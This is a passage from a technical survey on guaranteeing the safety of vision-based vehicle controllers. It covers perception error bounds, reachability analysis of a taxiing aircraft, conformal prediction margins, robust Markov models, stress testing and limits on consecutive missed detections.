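and for a vehicle that starts on the line, the root-mean-square offset never exceeds $e_0/(\sqrt{3} - g)$. The table compares the two limits for $e_0 = 0.2$ m.

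| $g$ | Limit for errors in any direction | Root-mean-square limit for independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 0.12 m |
| 0.5 | 0.40 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.8 | 1.0 m | 0.21 m |
| 0.95 | 4.0 m | 0.26 m |
| 1 | none | 0.27 m |

An analyst who assumed that error directions were independent would see nothing unusual at $g = 1$. The errors in Watson and colleagues' dark taxiing images favoured one side, so the first limit is the better guide there.

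The motion also makes large errors follow one another. With $g = 0.8$, the error can reach 0.2 m on the line but 1.0 m at an offset of one metre, and half of any offset carries over to the next step. The errors may still be independent given the offset, so a table of error rates by state can represent this feedback, but only if someone has measured the rates in the states the vehicle drifts into.

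### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and known, and that the image depends only on the vehicle's state in some unknown way. Their bound uses four quantities:

- $R_0$, the largest perception error at the training points;
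- $S$, the rate at which the error can grow with distance from a training point, up to a radius $r$;
- $D_0$, how far the vehicle would stray from the training data with perfect perception;
- $\varphi$, the controller's sensitivity, meaning the largest deviation that a sequence of errors of size one can cause.

If the vehicle is never more than $D$ from the training data, its perception error $E$ is at most $R_0 + SD$. If the error is never larger than $E$, the vehicle strays at most $D_0 + \varphi E$. Combining the two gives

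$$D \leq \frac{D_0 + \varphi R_0}{1 - S\varphi}, \qquad E \leq \frac{R_0 + S D_0}{1 - S\varphi},$$

as long as $S\varphi < 1$ and the bound on $D$ is no larger than $r$. (The published bound on $E$ lacks the factor $S$ before $D_0$, but the proof implies it.) In the scalar example, an error of one metre moves the vehicle by 0.5 m at the next step, and 0.25 m, 0.125 m and so on remain at later steps. These add up to one metre, so $\varphi = 1$. With the line as the only training point, $D_0 = 0$, $R_0 = e_0$ and $S = g$, and the bound on $D$ becomes $e_0/(1-g)$. The radius condition adds that this offset must lie within the range where developers have checked the slope. For $e_0 = 0.2$ m and $g = 0.8$, they need images from up to a metre either side of the line.

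The designer cannot do much about $S$ once the network is trained, but $\varphi$ depends on the controller. Dean and colleagues add the condition on $\varphi$ to a standard controller-design calculation. The resulting controller reacts less to perception errors and follows a changing route less closely. To estimate $S$, they sample densely around every training point, take the steepest increase in error they observe, and add a margin for the gaps between samples. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a grid with ten points per variable and four variables needs 10,000 samples around each training point.

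The condition $S\varphi < 1$ is conservative, but Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems in which nobody can relax it without knowing more about the errors. If the design allows $\varphi$ to reach $1/S$, some error function with slope $S$ makes the target position unstable. In the scalar example, this function is $e = -x$, which means the network outputs an offset of zero everywhere.

They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard-camera images from the CARLA simulator. They estimated position in CARLA with either a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images or visual odometry that matched each new image against about 200 reference images from known positions. Standard controllers drove the system away from the training data until perception failed, while controllers that met the condition kept it close to the data. The simulated vehicle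 could accelerate independently in two directions, which is much simpler than steering a car. The images also had no hidden condition, such as intermittent glare, that would make the same position produce different images. A slope measured in clear weather does not indicate the error in glare. Dean and colleagues expect their results to extend to disturbances that affect the perception system only to a limited degree.

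A low average error is not enough for such guarantees. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) constructs a system that moves away from zero unless the controller holds it back. Its perception is perfect within a known interval except at one point, and it reports zero at that point and everywhere outside the interval. If the planned route passes through the bad point, the false reading triggers a command that pushes the system to the edge of the interval. From there the controller receives only zeros, and the system keeps moving away from zero. A test on random positions would almost certainly miss the bad point.

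They therefore look for a bound that holds at every point in a region. Developers drive the vehicle to random target positions with the help of a simple but noisy extra sensor, and resets between drives keep the samples independent. The learned map estimates a position by averaging the recorded positions of similar training images. If the sampled region is large enough and the errors small enough for the vehicle to stay inside it, a controller that treats the estimates as true performs nearly as well as one with perfect perception. Apart from a logarithmic term, the gap shrinks in proportion to

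$$T^{-1/(p+4)},$$

where $T$ is the number of training samples and $p$ is the number of state variables that determine the image. With two position coordinates, halving the guaranteed gap takes 64 times as much data, and with heading as a third variable, 128 times.

In the simulations, two vehicles failed after leaving the sampled region. One was a drone with a downward-facing camera that collected training images on circles with radii between 35 and 45 m. It then followed an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 m successfully, but failed when the shorter half-axis was 32 m. Its errors grew as it entered the sparsely sampled area, and it then left the sampled region altogether. It briefly regained accurate perception but did not recover.

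The other failure involved a car whose route lay entirely within the sampled positions. The camera image also depended on the car's heading, and the training drives had covered few headings at each position. A small error turned the car to an unfamiliar heading, and further errors took it out of the sampled region. The car completed the same route using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which adds new images to its map during the drive. In a separate test over a grid of positions, SLAM had large errors only where a building, wall or statue blocked the view.

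### Mapping the failures of a taxiing aircraft

An analyst with a realistic simulator can work out which starting positions lead to an accident without bounding the perception errors. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did this for a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s using TaxiNet, the same kind of network that Watson and colleagues analysed. They divided the aircraft's sideways position, position along the runway and heading into a grid of about one million states. For each state, they rendered the camera image in the X-Plane flight simulator, ran the network on it and recorded the steering command.

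Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the runway edge, counted as negative off the runway. The value of a state is the smallest $l$ that the aircraft reaches on its path from there:

$$V(x, t) = \min_{\tau \in [t, T]} l\big(\text{state at time } \tau\big).$$

A state is unsafe if $V \leq 0$. The computer finds $V$ by working backwards in time from the end of the period, using an equation that relates each state's value to the values of the states it moves into. It therefore needs each image only once, even though many paths pass through the same state. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate drive from every state would have taken 67.5 days.

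In a fixed environment, a state always gives the same image and therefore the same error. The method tracks how one error leads to the next instead of assuming that errors are independent. However, it covers only the runway and time of day in the simulator, and the result is approximate between grid points.

To isolate the effect of perception, the researchers also calculated the unsafe states for an ideal network that always reports the true position. Most of the additional unsafe states with the real network were near the runway edges. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centre line, the image showed only a small part of the runway, and the position estimates were poor. These are the states where the aircraft most needs accurate steering. There were more unsafe states on the right side because the camera sits on the right wing and captures more of the runway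 from the left of the centre line.

Another failure began well inside the runway. About 110 m along it, the network mistook a painted side strip for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the strip in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. At night the strip was too dark to affect the estimate, and the aircraft taxied correctly from the same starting position. Darkness caused failures elsewhere, for example near the left edge about 190 m along, where the centre line was barely visible. A random search needed an average of 145 simulated drives to find one case of the side-strip failure.

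In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid with a neural network that learns the value function. This let them add three times of day and two cloud conditions on five runways. Clouds made little difference, probably because TaxiNet blurs and shrinks the image before processing it.

Some large errors in TaxiNet's estimates did no harm because the controller corrected them later, while some small errors led the aircraft off the runway. Disagreement between five separately trained versions of TaxiNet did not reliably identify unsafe states either, because in some of them all five agreed on a wrong answer.

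The researchers then trained a classifier to flag images from unsafe states. The aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image and eventually stops if the flags continue. This reduced the share of unsafe states from 25.75% to 14.83%. The test images were taken in the evening, some of them at runways absent from the training data. On these images, the classifier caught 99.2% of unsafe images on average, slightly below the intended 99.5%. Its mistakes clustered at the boundary of the unsafe region, where nearly identical images can have different outcomes. The classifier could therefore misclassify several images in a row as an aircraft moves along that boundary.

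More recent work has tried to avoid sampling a simulator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to generate the camera image from the vehicle's state alone, then bounds all paths of the closed loop. On four benchmarks, its reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller than those from an earlier type of image generator. The guarantee holds only for the generated images, and the paper leaves its transfer to the real system to future work. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* treats perception as a fixed function of the state and the environment, as Chakraborty and Bansal do, and aims to correct its output while the system runs.

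### Why recorded error rates do not carry over

An error rate measured on recorded drives is an average over the states the recorded vehicle visited. Suppose a human driver spends 98% of frames within a metre of the lane centre, where the perception network fails in 2% of frames, and the other 2% further out, where it fails in 40%. The error rate on the recording is then 2.8%. If the automated car spends 20% of its frames further out, the same network fails in 9.6% of them overall.

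*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes the usual assumption that a new controller changes how often each state occurs but not the errors in a given state. It divides the states into regions, calculates an error bound for each, and enlarges the bounds because the new controller may visit different states within a region. Using a separate error rate for each distance band requires the same assumption.

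The assumption can fail when the recorded driver responded to something the model leaves out. In the earlier example, the sun blinds the camera on one approach in ten, and the network then misses the stopped vehicle in half of the frames. Suppose human drivers always slow down when the sun is low. The recordings then contain no misses at high speed, so a table of miss rates by speed would show zero at high speed. An automated car that keeps its speed in low sun would still miss the vehicle in half of its frames. Adding more human drives would not correct the table.

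Developers can instead record the automated car itself. This removes the mismatch only until they use the recordings to change the car. Dean and colleagues point out that data collected with one controller is distributed differently from the data that a controller built on it will produce. Retraining has a similar effect. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on images from unsafe states, the volume of unsafe states fell by 20%, but some states became worse. On another runway, the aircraft still failed where a second runway joined from the side, a layout that the added images did not contain. Chakraborty and colleagues describe retraining as iterative and carried out one round.

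The same difficulty affects safety margins. Conformal prediction sets an error bound from recorded errors. With 999 recorded errors, the 950th smallest bounds a new error with at least 95% probability, provided that the new error comes from the same distribution. Suppose a car passes an obstacle at 5 m plus a margin, and 95% of its position errors are below 0.5 m plus a tenth of the distance. Recordings made without a margin give a bound of 1.0 m. If the car uses this bound as its margin, it passes at 6 m, where the bound should be 1.1 m, so the guarantee no longer holds. Repeating the process gives margins of 1.11 m and then 1.111 m, where the margin settles. It would grow without limit if the errors increased by a metre or more for each metre of distance, as in the scalar example at $g = 1$.

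*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous distribution shift". In its setting, the shift arises because other road users or robots react to the new margin, and the method searches for a margin that remains correct for the behaviour it causes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) updates the controller in rounds and adds an allowance to each new margin for the difference between the old and new controllers. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also corrects for the shift that new margins cause in systems with several interacting agents.

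Another approach weights each recorded error by how often its situation occurs under the new controller relative to the recorded data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these ratios are hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, as camera images do, and estimation errors invalidate the guarantee. The bounds in the two Dean papers avoid this problem because they hold at every point in a region, whatever path the controller takes through it, but they require the dense sampling described above.

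### Planning routes for good perception

A controller can also take image quality into account when choosing its path. Most of this work concerns drones that determine their position from camera images. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) first plans the fastest flight through a series of gates. This plan often points the camera where no gate is visible, so uncertainty about the drone's position grows rapidly. Adding gate visibility to the planning objective keeps the gates in view for more of the flight.

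The number of visible landmarks is a crude measure of image quality, since some landmarks are unreliable. *SCREP* (2025) trains a network to estimate the uncertainty of each point in the image and turns the camera towards the reliable ones. The drone's position error was 15.0% lower on average than with a camera that always faced the direction of flight, and 4.9% lower than with the same planner without the uncertainty estimates. *UNSEEN* (2026) also steers the camera towards landmarks with low uncertainty. *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments* (2026) applies the idea to a robot exploring an unknown space. It chooses intermediate goals that keep trackable features in view, and takes into account that fast motion can degrade tracking.

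A plan that gives up speed for a better view takes longer than the fastest plan, which ignores perception. The added time may be small for a drone, which can turn its camera without changing its route, and larger for a car with a fixed camera, which has to change its path or slow down. Planning for perception also takes computation. *GFM-Planner* (2025) notes that the uncertainty at one point on a path depends on all the observations before it, so comparing paths exactly means simulating the observations along each. It instead scores each position by how well a LiDAR could determine the robot's location there. In *SCREP*, planning a trajectory took 28.3 ms on average, which is fast enough to run during flight.

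These planners depend on a prediction of how good perception will be. If the prediction is too optimistic in some places, the planner will tend to choose those places. TaxiNet's five versions agreed on wrong answers in some unsafe states, so low estimated uncertainty alone would be a poor reason to steer toward a state. The reported gains are in the drone's estimate of its own position, and they do not show that a planned route makes a detector less likely to miss an obstacle.

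### When the safe action worsens the view

An action that reduces danger can also make perception worse. A drone with a fixed forward camera has to tilt backwards to brake, which points the camera upwards and away from whatever the drone is braking for. A car that leaves a longer gap to the vehicle ahead has more time to stop, but its detector works less well at the greater distance.

The closest evidence comes from Chakraborty and Bansal's study of an indoor robot that used a camera to steer around furniture. Near chairs and tables, where small errors matter most, obstacles blocked much of the image, and the network chose waypoints that did not turn the robot far enough. When the robot started further from the chairs, it had a clearer view and reached its goal. A robot that has come too close may therefore have to back away before it can steer around the obstacle. If it stops when it is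 uncertain, the image stays the same, and a network without memory will repeat its error for as long as the robot waits.

The scalar example can include this effect. Suppose each steering correction also disturbs the next image, so that the largest error is $e_0 + g|x| + h|c|$, where $c$ is the previous correction, and let $K$ be the share of the reported offset that the controller corrects. By the same reasoning as before, the offset stays within

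$$\frac{e_0}{1 - g - 2hK},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. With $e_0 = 0.2$ m, $g = 0.5$ and $h = 0.3$, correcting half of the offset guarantees only 1.0 m, compared with 0.4 m if steering did not affect the image. Correcting a quarter guarantees 0.57 m. The formula is conservative, because the largest corrections and the most harmful errors do not coincide. Gentler steering also takes longer to bring the vehicle back after a gust of wind, so the best value of $K$ depends on how strongly steering disturbs the image, which developers would have to measure with the vehicle under its own control.

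## Bounding the worst sequence of errors

The limit of $e_0/(1-g)$ for the steered vehicle came from assuming that each error can take any value up to a maximum, regardless of the other errors. The same assumption works for systems that nobody can solve by hand. The analyst bounds the size of each error and computes the reachable set, which contains every state that errors within the bound can produce. If the set contains no unsafe state, the vehicle is safe whether its errors are independent, drift slowly or all point the same way. The analyst doesn't need a model of how the errors are correlated but does have to justify the bound.

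### Why the order of errors does not matter

Take the vehicle that corrects half of its reported offset at each step, with errors of at most 0.2 m. If $X_k$ is the set of possible offsets at step $k$, then

$$X_{k+1} = 0.5\,X_k \oplus [-0.1,\ 0.1],$$

where $\oplus$ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. For a vehicle that starts on the line, the set extends 0.1 m to either side after one step, 0.15 m after two and 0.175 m after three, and it never exceeds 0.2 m. Each step adds every permitted error to every offset that earlier errors could have caused, so no sequence can lead outside the set.

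The most harmful sequence of errors depends on the controller, and for this one it is a constant error. A controller that corrected one and a half times the reported offset would overshoot at every step. A constant error of 0.2 m would then leave the vehicle 0.2 m from the line, but a 0.2 m error that changed direction at every step would push it towards 0.6 m from the line. The recursion gives the 0.6 m limit without the analyst having to guess the worst sequence.

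Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, use the general form for linear systems:

$$X_{k+1} = (A + BK)\,X_k \oplus (-BK)\,[-\eta, \eta] \oplus W.$$

Here $A$ describes how the system moves without control, $B$ the effect of a command and $K$ the controller. The largest estimation error is $\eta$, and $W$ contains the effects of other disturbances. They obtain $\eta$ by calculating how far the network's output can move when the image changes by a limited amount. For a small network that outputs about 0 for handwritten even digits and 1 for odd ones, the output could move by about 0.1 on average over 100 images, and by 0.29 in the worst case. They assume that the network is exactly right on an undisturbed image, so the bound covers sensor noise and tampering but leaves out the network's own mistakes, which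 they describe as very hard to bound in general.

Missed detections do not fit this scheme, because a miss has no size. If the adversary can choose a miss in any frame, it will choose one in every frame, and the car in the running example always crashes. A useful analysis has to limit the number of misses or their probability.

### A game against the perception error

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), Lin, Pinto and Bansal extend the worst-case calculation to nonlinear vehicles. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally treats safety as a game between two players. One steers away from failure, and the other chooses disturbances such as wind. The standard game assumes that the steering player knows the true state, which a vehicle with imperfect perception does not. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the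 controller $\pi$ in advance, so that only the adversary still has choices to make. If the perception error is $e$, and there are no other disturbances, the vehicle moves according to

$$\dot x = f\big(x, \pi(x + e)\big).$$

As in Chakraborty and Bansal's study of taxiing, $l(x)$ is the distance to failure and the value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest $l$ that the vehicle reaches before the end time $T$. Here, the value assumes the most harmful errors of size at most $\bar e$. The computer starts from $V(x,T) = l(x)$ and works backwards in time with

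$$\min\Big\{\tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\ \ l(x) - V\Big\} = 0, \qquad H = \min_{|e| \leq \bar e} \nabla V \cdot f\big(x, \pi(x+e)\big).$$

$H$ measures how strongly a permitted error can push the vehicle towards lower values. The term $l(x) - V$ ensures that a path counts as a failure even if it enters an unsafe state only briefly. The minimisation is done separately at each state and instant, so an error need not depend on the one before it. If a state's value is positive, the vehicle stays safe from there under every sequence of errors within the bound.

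Calculating $H$ is difficult because the controller may respond to errors in complicated ways. In the taxiing example, the steering command always rises or always falls with each estimate, so the worst error lies at one end of its range and Lin and colleagues can calculate $H$ exactly. For a neural network controller, they use a verification tool to bound the commands that permitted errors can cause, then let the adversary choose any command within those bounds. Some of these commands may be impossible in reality, so the analysis can label a safe state unsafe, but it never labels an unsafe state safe.

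In one study, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, starting on the centre line, and has to stay within 10 m of it for 20 seconds. The error bounds were chosen to contain a given share of a network's errors on test images. The aircraft was safe with bounds containing up to 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7%, the original controller failed, but some other controller settings remained safe. A controller that reacted too strongly to the estimated sideways position overcorrected and left the runway. One that reacted too strongly to the estimated heading let the aircraft drift off course while its estimates showed it aligned.

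The 99.68% is the share of individual errors within the bounds, not the probability of a safe run, because the guarantee requires every error in the run to be within them. If the aircraft processed one image per second and the errors were independent, 6% of 20-second runs would contain an error outside the bounds. At ten images per second, 47% would. If the errors outside the bounds were clustered, fewer runs would contain one, but those runs would tend to contain several. A run with such an error may still end safely, but the analysis does not guarantee it.

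The second example is a rover that drives at night, based on a NASA concept for a lunar mission. It estimates its position from camera images, and the estimate gets worse in the dark. Lin and colleagues let the error limit grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction, and by 0.02 radians per second in heading, until the rover switches on its headlights. From this they calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so that it turns on the headlights, which use a lot of energy, only when necessary.

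For comparison, they also simulated 10,000 drives from each state on a grid, with errors drawn uniformly from the permitted range. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states found by solving the game. The estimates had settled after 1,000 drives per state, so more simulation would probably have helped little. Randomly drawn errors tend to cancel, whereas a harmful sequence keeps pushing the rover towards an obstacle.

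The method also gives tighter results than the established verification tool NNV, which encloses the possible states in a simple shape at each step. Each shape includes some states the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates from step to step. In a test with one obstacle, NNV's set of unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as Lin and colleagues' after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds.

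Both vehicles have only three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The taxiing grid has 101 points per variable, or about a million in total, and each calculation took at most two seconds. The rover's grid also includes time and has 100 million points. Each additional variable would multiply the number of points by about 100. Lin and colleagues name better scaling as future work.

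The small number of dimensions also makes it harder to exclude unrealistic errors. The adversary can instantly move the rover's position error from one end of its range to the other, which slowly accumulating drift would not do. An analyst could prevent this by adding the rover's three errors to the state and limiting how fast they change, but the grid would then need a million times as many points.

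### Error probabilities that hold after any history

Modeling missed detections requires an adversary that chooses probabilities, as in the interval Markov decision processes that Cleaveland and colleagues build from data. Whether such a model covers correlated errors depends on which probabilities its intervals contain. The theory comes from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), which address how to make decisions that remain good when the estimated transition probabilities are wrong.

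Iyengar calls a set of permitted probabilities "rectangular" if the adversary's choice at one step does not limit its choices at later steps. The adversary can then use a different probability each time the system returns to a state, and can base it on everything that has happened so far. Iyengar proves that the worst case still follows from a step-by-step calculation that needs only the current state. For a fixed controller, let $W_n(s)$ be the lowest probability of staying safe from step $n$ onwards. It is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in a safe state at the final step. In every other case,

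$$W_n(s) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,W_{n+1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the set of permitted transition probabilities.

Now suppose the real probabilities $p_h$ depend on the history $h$, as they do when misses come in bursts, but remain inside $\mathcal{P}(s)$ after every possible history. If $W_{n+1}$ is a valid lower bound from the next step onwards, then

$$P(\text{safe} \mid h) = \sum_{s'} p_h(s')\,P(\text{safe} \mid h, s') \geq \sum_{s'} p_h(s')\,W_{n+1}(s') \geq W_n(s).$$

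The bound holds at the final step, so it holds at every earlier one. An interval model therefore covers correlated misses if each interval contains the probability of a miss given the state and the entire history.

An interval that contains only the average miss rate does not meet this condition. For the two-state chain with 80% repeats, the earlier interval ending at 9.4% is wrong as soon as the first miss occurs. Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, builds the permitted sets from statistical confidence regions, which suits their purpose because they were concerned with estimation error, not bursts.

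An interval that is valid for this chain has to run from about 1% to 80%. The model checker can then use 80% in all five critical frames, so the bound on the probability of a crash is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

compared with the chain's true value of 0.02. The whole factor of 16 comes from the first of the five frames. The network misses that frame with a probability of 5%, but the model has to allow for the possibility that it has just missed the one before.

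The analyst can recover this loss by adding the previous output to the state and using one interval after a detection and another after a miss. The crash probability is then about 0.4% if the frame before the critical five was a detection and 33% if it was a miss. Weighting these by 95% and 5% gives 2% again. However, this requires the analyst to measure how the miss rate depends on the previous output, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

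The wide interval gives a loose bound, but it also covers causes that the analyst has not identified. In the model with a hidden glare condition, the probability of a miss given all earlier outputs never exceeds 77%, so the 33% bound holds there as well, although the true probability is 1.4%. The approach stops being useful if the network never recognises certain vehicles, because after a long series of misses the probability of another one is then close to 100%, and so is the bound.

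A less powerful adversary would give tighter results in some cases. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes "dynamic" uncertainty, where the adversary can choose new probabilities at each step, from "static" uncertainty, where earlier choices restrict later ones. Both give the same bound for a burst of misses, because the worst choice is always the highest miss rate. The bounds can differ greatly for a pattern such as a detection followed by a miss. If the miss rate can lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, this pattern has a probability of at most 25% when the adversary must keep one rate, and up to 64% when the adversary can switch. But the static version assumes that the miss rate stays constant, which would not hold if a cloud passed.

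### Bounds that hold for a whole run

For position errors, the remaining problem is to find a bound that no error in a run exceeds. A bound that holds for 95% of frames is far too weak, because over 90 steps with independent errors, 99% of runs would contain at least one larger error. One remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability of 0.05 equally among the steps, so that each step's bound fails with a probability of at most 0.05/90. This is valid for any correlation, but conformal prediction then needs at least 1,799 recorded runs to give a finite bound. With exactly 1,799 runs, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

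Scoring each recorded run by its largest error is more efficient. With 1,500 runs, the 1,426th smallest score bounds every error in a new run with probability at least 95%. The runs have to be independent of one another and similar to the new run, but errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. Correlation tends to make the bound smaller, because the largest of 90 nearly identical errors is usually smaller than the largest of 90 independent ones.

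A single bound for the whole state space has to allow for the places where perception is worst. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into $M$ regions. A run's score in each region is its largest error there, and each region's bound can fail with a probability of at most $0.05/M$, so the probability that any bound fails is at most 5%. With seven regions and 1,500 runs, each bound is the 1,491st smallest score, whereas a single bound would be the 1,426th. Dividing the state space helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to make up for using these more extreme scores.

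A search algorithm places the boundaries between regions to keep the bounds small, especially in regions that the system visits often and early in the run, because early inaccuracies grow over time. The researchers set aside 500 runs for this search. The program Verisig then computes the reachable sets, adding the error range $[-\eta_i, \eta_i]$ to the measurement whenever the system is in region $i$. If a reachable set crosses a boundary, Verisig has to follow each case separately, which takes more time.

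Waite and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and the controller received the exact speed. The track is 1.8 units long.

| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole track | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
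| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

Optimising the seven regions made the largest reachable set eight times smaller than with a single bound, but the computation took five times as long. The position of the boundaries matters a great deal. Five equal regions gave a set of size 0.520, larger than the 0.230 with four.

The same researchers extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025) by letting the permitted failure probability differ between regions. They applied it to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR to drive round a corner. Here they compared it only with separate bounds for each time step, and the gain was small. The total area of the reachable sets fell from 2.469 m² to 2.456 m², and the guaranteed distance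 to the wall rose from 19.82 cm to 20.95 cm. The calculation took 212.5 hours, mainly because the controller always steers fully left or fully right and the program has to follow both cases whenever either is possible. Merging similar cases more aggressively reduced the time to 49.3 hours but also reduced the guaranteed distance to 8.99 cm.

All these guarantees apply to 95% of runs, and a persistent condition could account for most of the other 5%. In the earlier example, the sun makes 5% of approaches difficult, and the car could crash on all of them without contradicting a 95% guarantee. Reducing the permitted failure probability to one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs, all with the controller that the developer intends to use.

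Lin and colleagues could use a bound of this kind instead of one that covers a share of individual errors. Their taxiing result would then hold with a stated probability per run. Region-specific bounds would also suit their method, which looks for the worst error separately at each state and so would not have to follow several cases at a boundary between regions.

### Searching for a failing sequence

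Reachable sets are impractical for a complete driving system with dozens of state variables. Developers can instead search a simulator for error sequences that cause an accident. In adaptive stress testing, a program chooses the simulated errors step by step and learns by trial and error. It earns a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable errors, so it looks for the most likely failing sequence:

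$$\max_{e_1, \dots, e_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}) \quad \text{such that the run ends in failure.}$$

The probabilities $p$ come from an error model, so the choice of model affects both which sequence the program finds and how likely that sequence appears to be. Suppose the vehicle that corrects half of its reported offset has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and fails if it is more than 0.3 m to the right of its line. If the errors are independent, the most likely failing sequence is a series of growing errors in one direction, ending with about 0.06, 0.11, 0.23 and 0.45 m, and the vehicle fails at one step in 10 million. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, the most likely cause is an error of about 0.3 m that lasts for several steps, and the vehicle fails at seven steps in 10,000. A developer who used the independent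 model would probably dismiss the failure as too rare to matter.

Rare-event sampling estimates the probability of failure instead of looking for a single sequence. The simulator makes errors more frequent than they really are and then corrects for this by weighting each run. In the running example, a simulator that misses half of all frames produces five misses in a row in one run out of 32. Without this adjustment, it would take more than three million runs on average to see one under independence. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, each failing run has a weight of

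$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.5}\right)^5 = 0.00001,$$

and the estimate is the correct 3.1 in 10 million. If the misses actually follow the chain with 80% repeats, the weight should be 0.66, and the same simulated failures imply a risk of 2%.

A failing sequence that the search finds is a real failure of the simulated system, and developers can replay it and correct the cause. If the search finds nothing, there may still be failures. Chakraborty and Bansal's random search found the side-strip failure but could easily have missed a rarer one. If the reachable sets contain no unsafe state, no permitted sequence causes a failure, but they may contain an unsafe state only because the calculation was imprecise.

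### How improbable is the worst sequence?

Critics of worst-case analysis object that the worst sequence of errors is too improbable to design for. Protecting against it makes a car drive more slowly and brake more often, and makes the rover use energy for its lights. The objection is convincing for some sequences. The controller that overshoots is in most danger from errors that change direction at every step, in time with the vehicle's swings. Errors unrelated to the vehicle's position would hardly ever do this for long.

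The usual reply to the objection that the worst sequence is too improbable to matter is that nobody knows how improbable it is. Suppose a vehicle leaves its lane if 50 errors in a row point in the same direction. If each error is equally likely to point left or right, independently of the others, this happens in about 2 of every $10^{15}$ sequences of 50. If each error instead has a 95% chance of pointing the same way as the one before, it happens in about 8% of them. The objection relies on the first figure, which assumes independent errors, and the worst-case approach was meant to avoid that assumption.

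Errors that favour one direction do occur, as in Watson and colleagues' dark taxiway images. Even an error that changes direction in time with the vehicle is plausible if it depends on the vehicle's position, because the vehicle's motion then determines when the error changes direction.

The reply does not justify allowing every sequence. If the analysis allows any number of consecutive misses, no car that depends on its camera passes, however good the camera is. Developers have to rule out some sequences for a reason that does not assume independent errors. For the rover, the reason could be that its position estimate cannot jump by a metre between two images. For the braking car, it would have to be evidence that the network always detects the stopped vehicle again within a certain number of frames.

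## Limits on consecutive perception failures

A worst-case analysis of the braking car requires a limit on how long the network can go without detecting the stopped vehicle. Since the 1990s, engineers who design real-time computers have used similar limits for missed deadlines, which occur when a control program on a busy processor does not finish a calculation within a set time. A hard real-time system must never miss a deadline, whereas a soft one can miss deadlines at any time.

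*Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosí, 2001) described a class between hard and soft real-time systems. It observed that most hard real-time systems could miss some deadlines if the misses followed a known and predictable pattern. It defined four ways to limit the misses within a window of consecutive steps, and worked out when one limit is stricter than another.

The most common form is the weakly-hard constraint $(m, K)$, which allows at most $m$ failures in any $K$ consecutive steps. With $(2, 10)$, two steps in a row can fail, but at least eight good steps must follow. A limit of at most $m$ failures in a row is the special case $K = m + 1$. For the braking car without a tracker, the limit is $(4, 5)$. Some authors use $m$ to count successes instead, but here it always counts failures. For example, in a survey by Salamun, Pavić and colleagues (2023), *Weakly Hard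 Real-Time Model for Control Systems*, a robot's task with the constraint $(1, 5)$ must finish on time at least once in five attempts, so it can fail four times.

When the same robot has to avoid an obstacle, the extra calculation raises its processor load to 110%. The limits let the scheduler, which decides when each task runs, skip up to four of every five signal-light updates and one of every five battery checks, bringing the load back to 100%. The lights then refresh 20 times a second instead of 100, a difference people don't notice. The designers choose which steps fail, so they know that the limit holds.

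### A vehicle that drifts when it cannot see

Suppose a vehicle's offset from its line grows by 20% per frame unless the controller corrects it:

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k).$$

In a good frame the controller applies $u = -0.9\,x$, which leaves $0.3\,x$. In a missed frame it applies nothing, and the offset becomes $1.2\,x$. After six misses and one good frame, the offset is

$$1.2^6 \times 0.3 \approx 0.896$$

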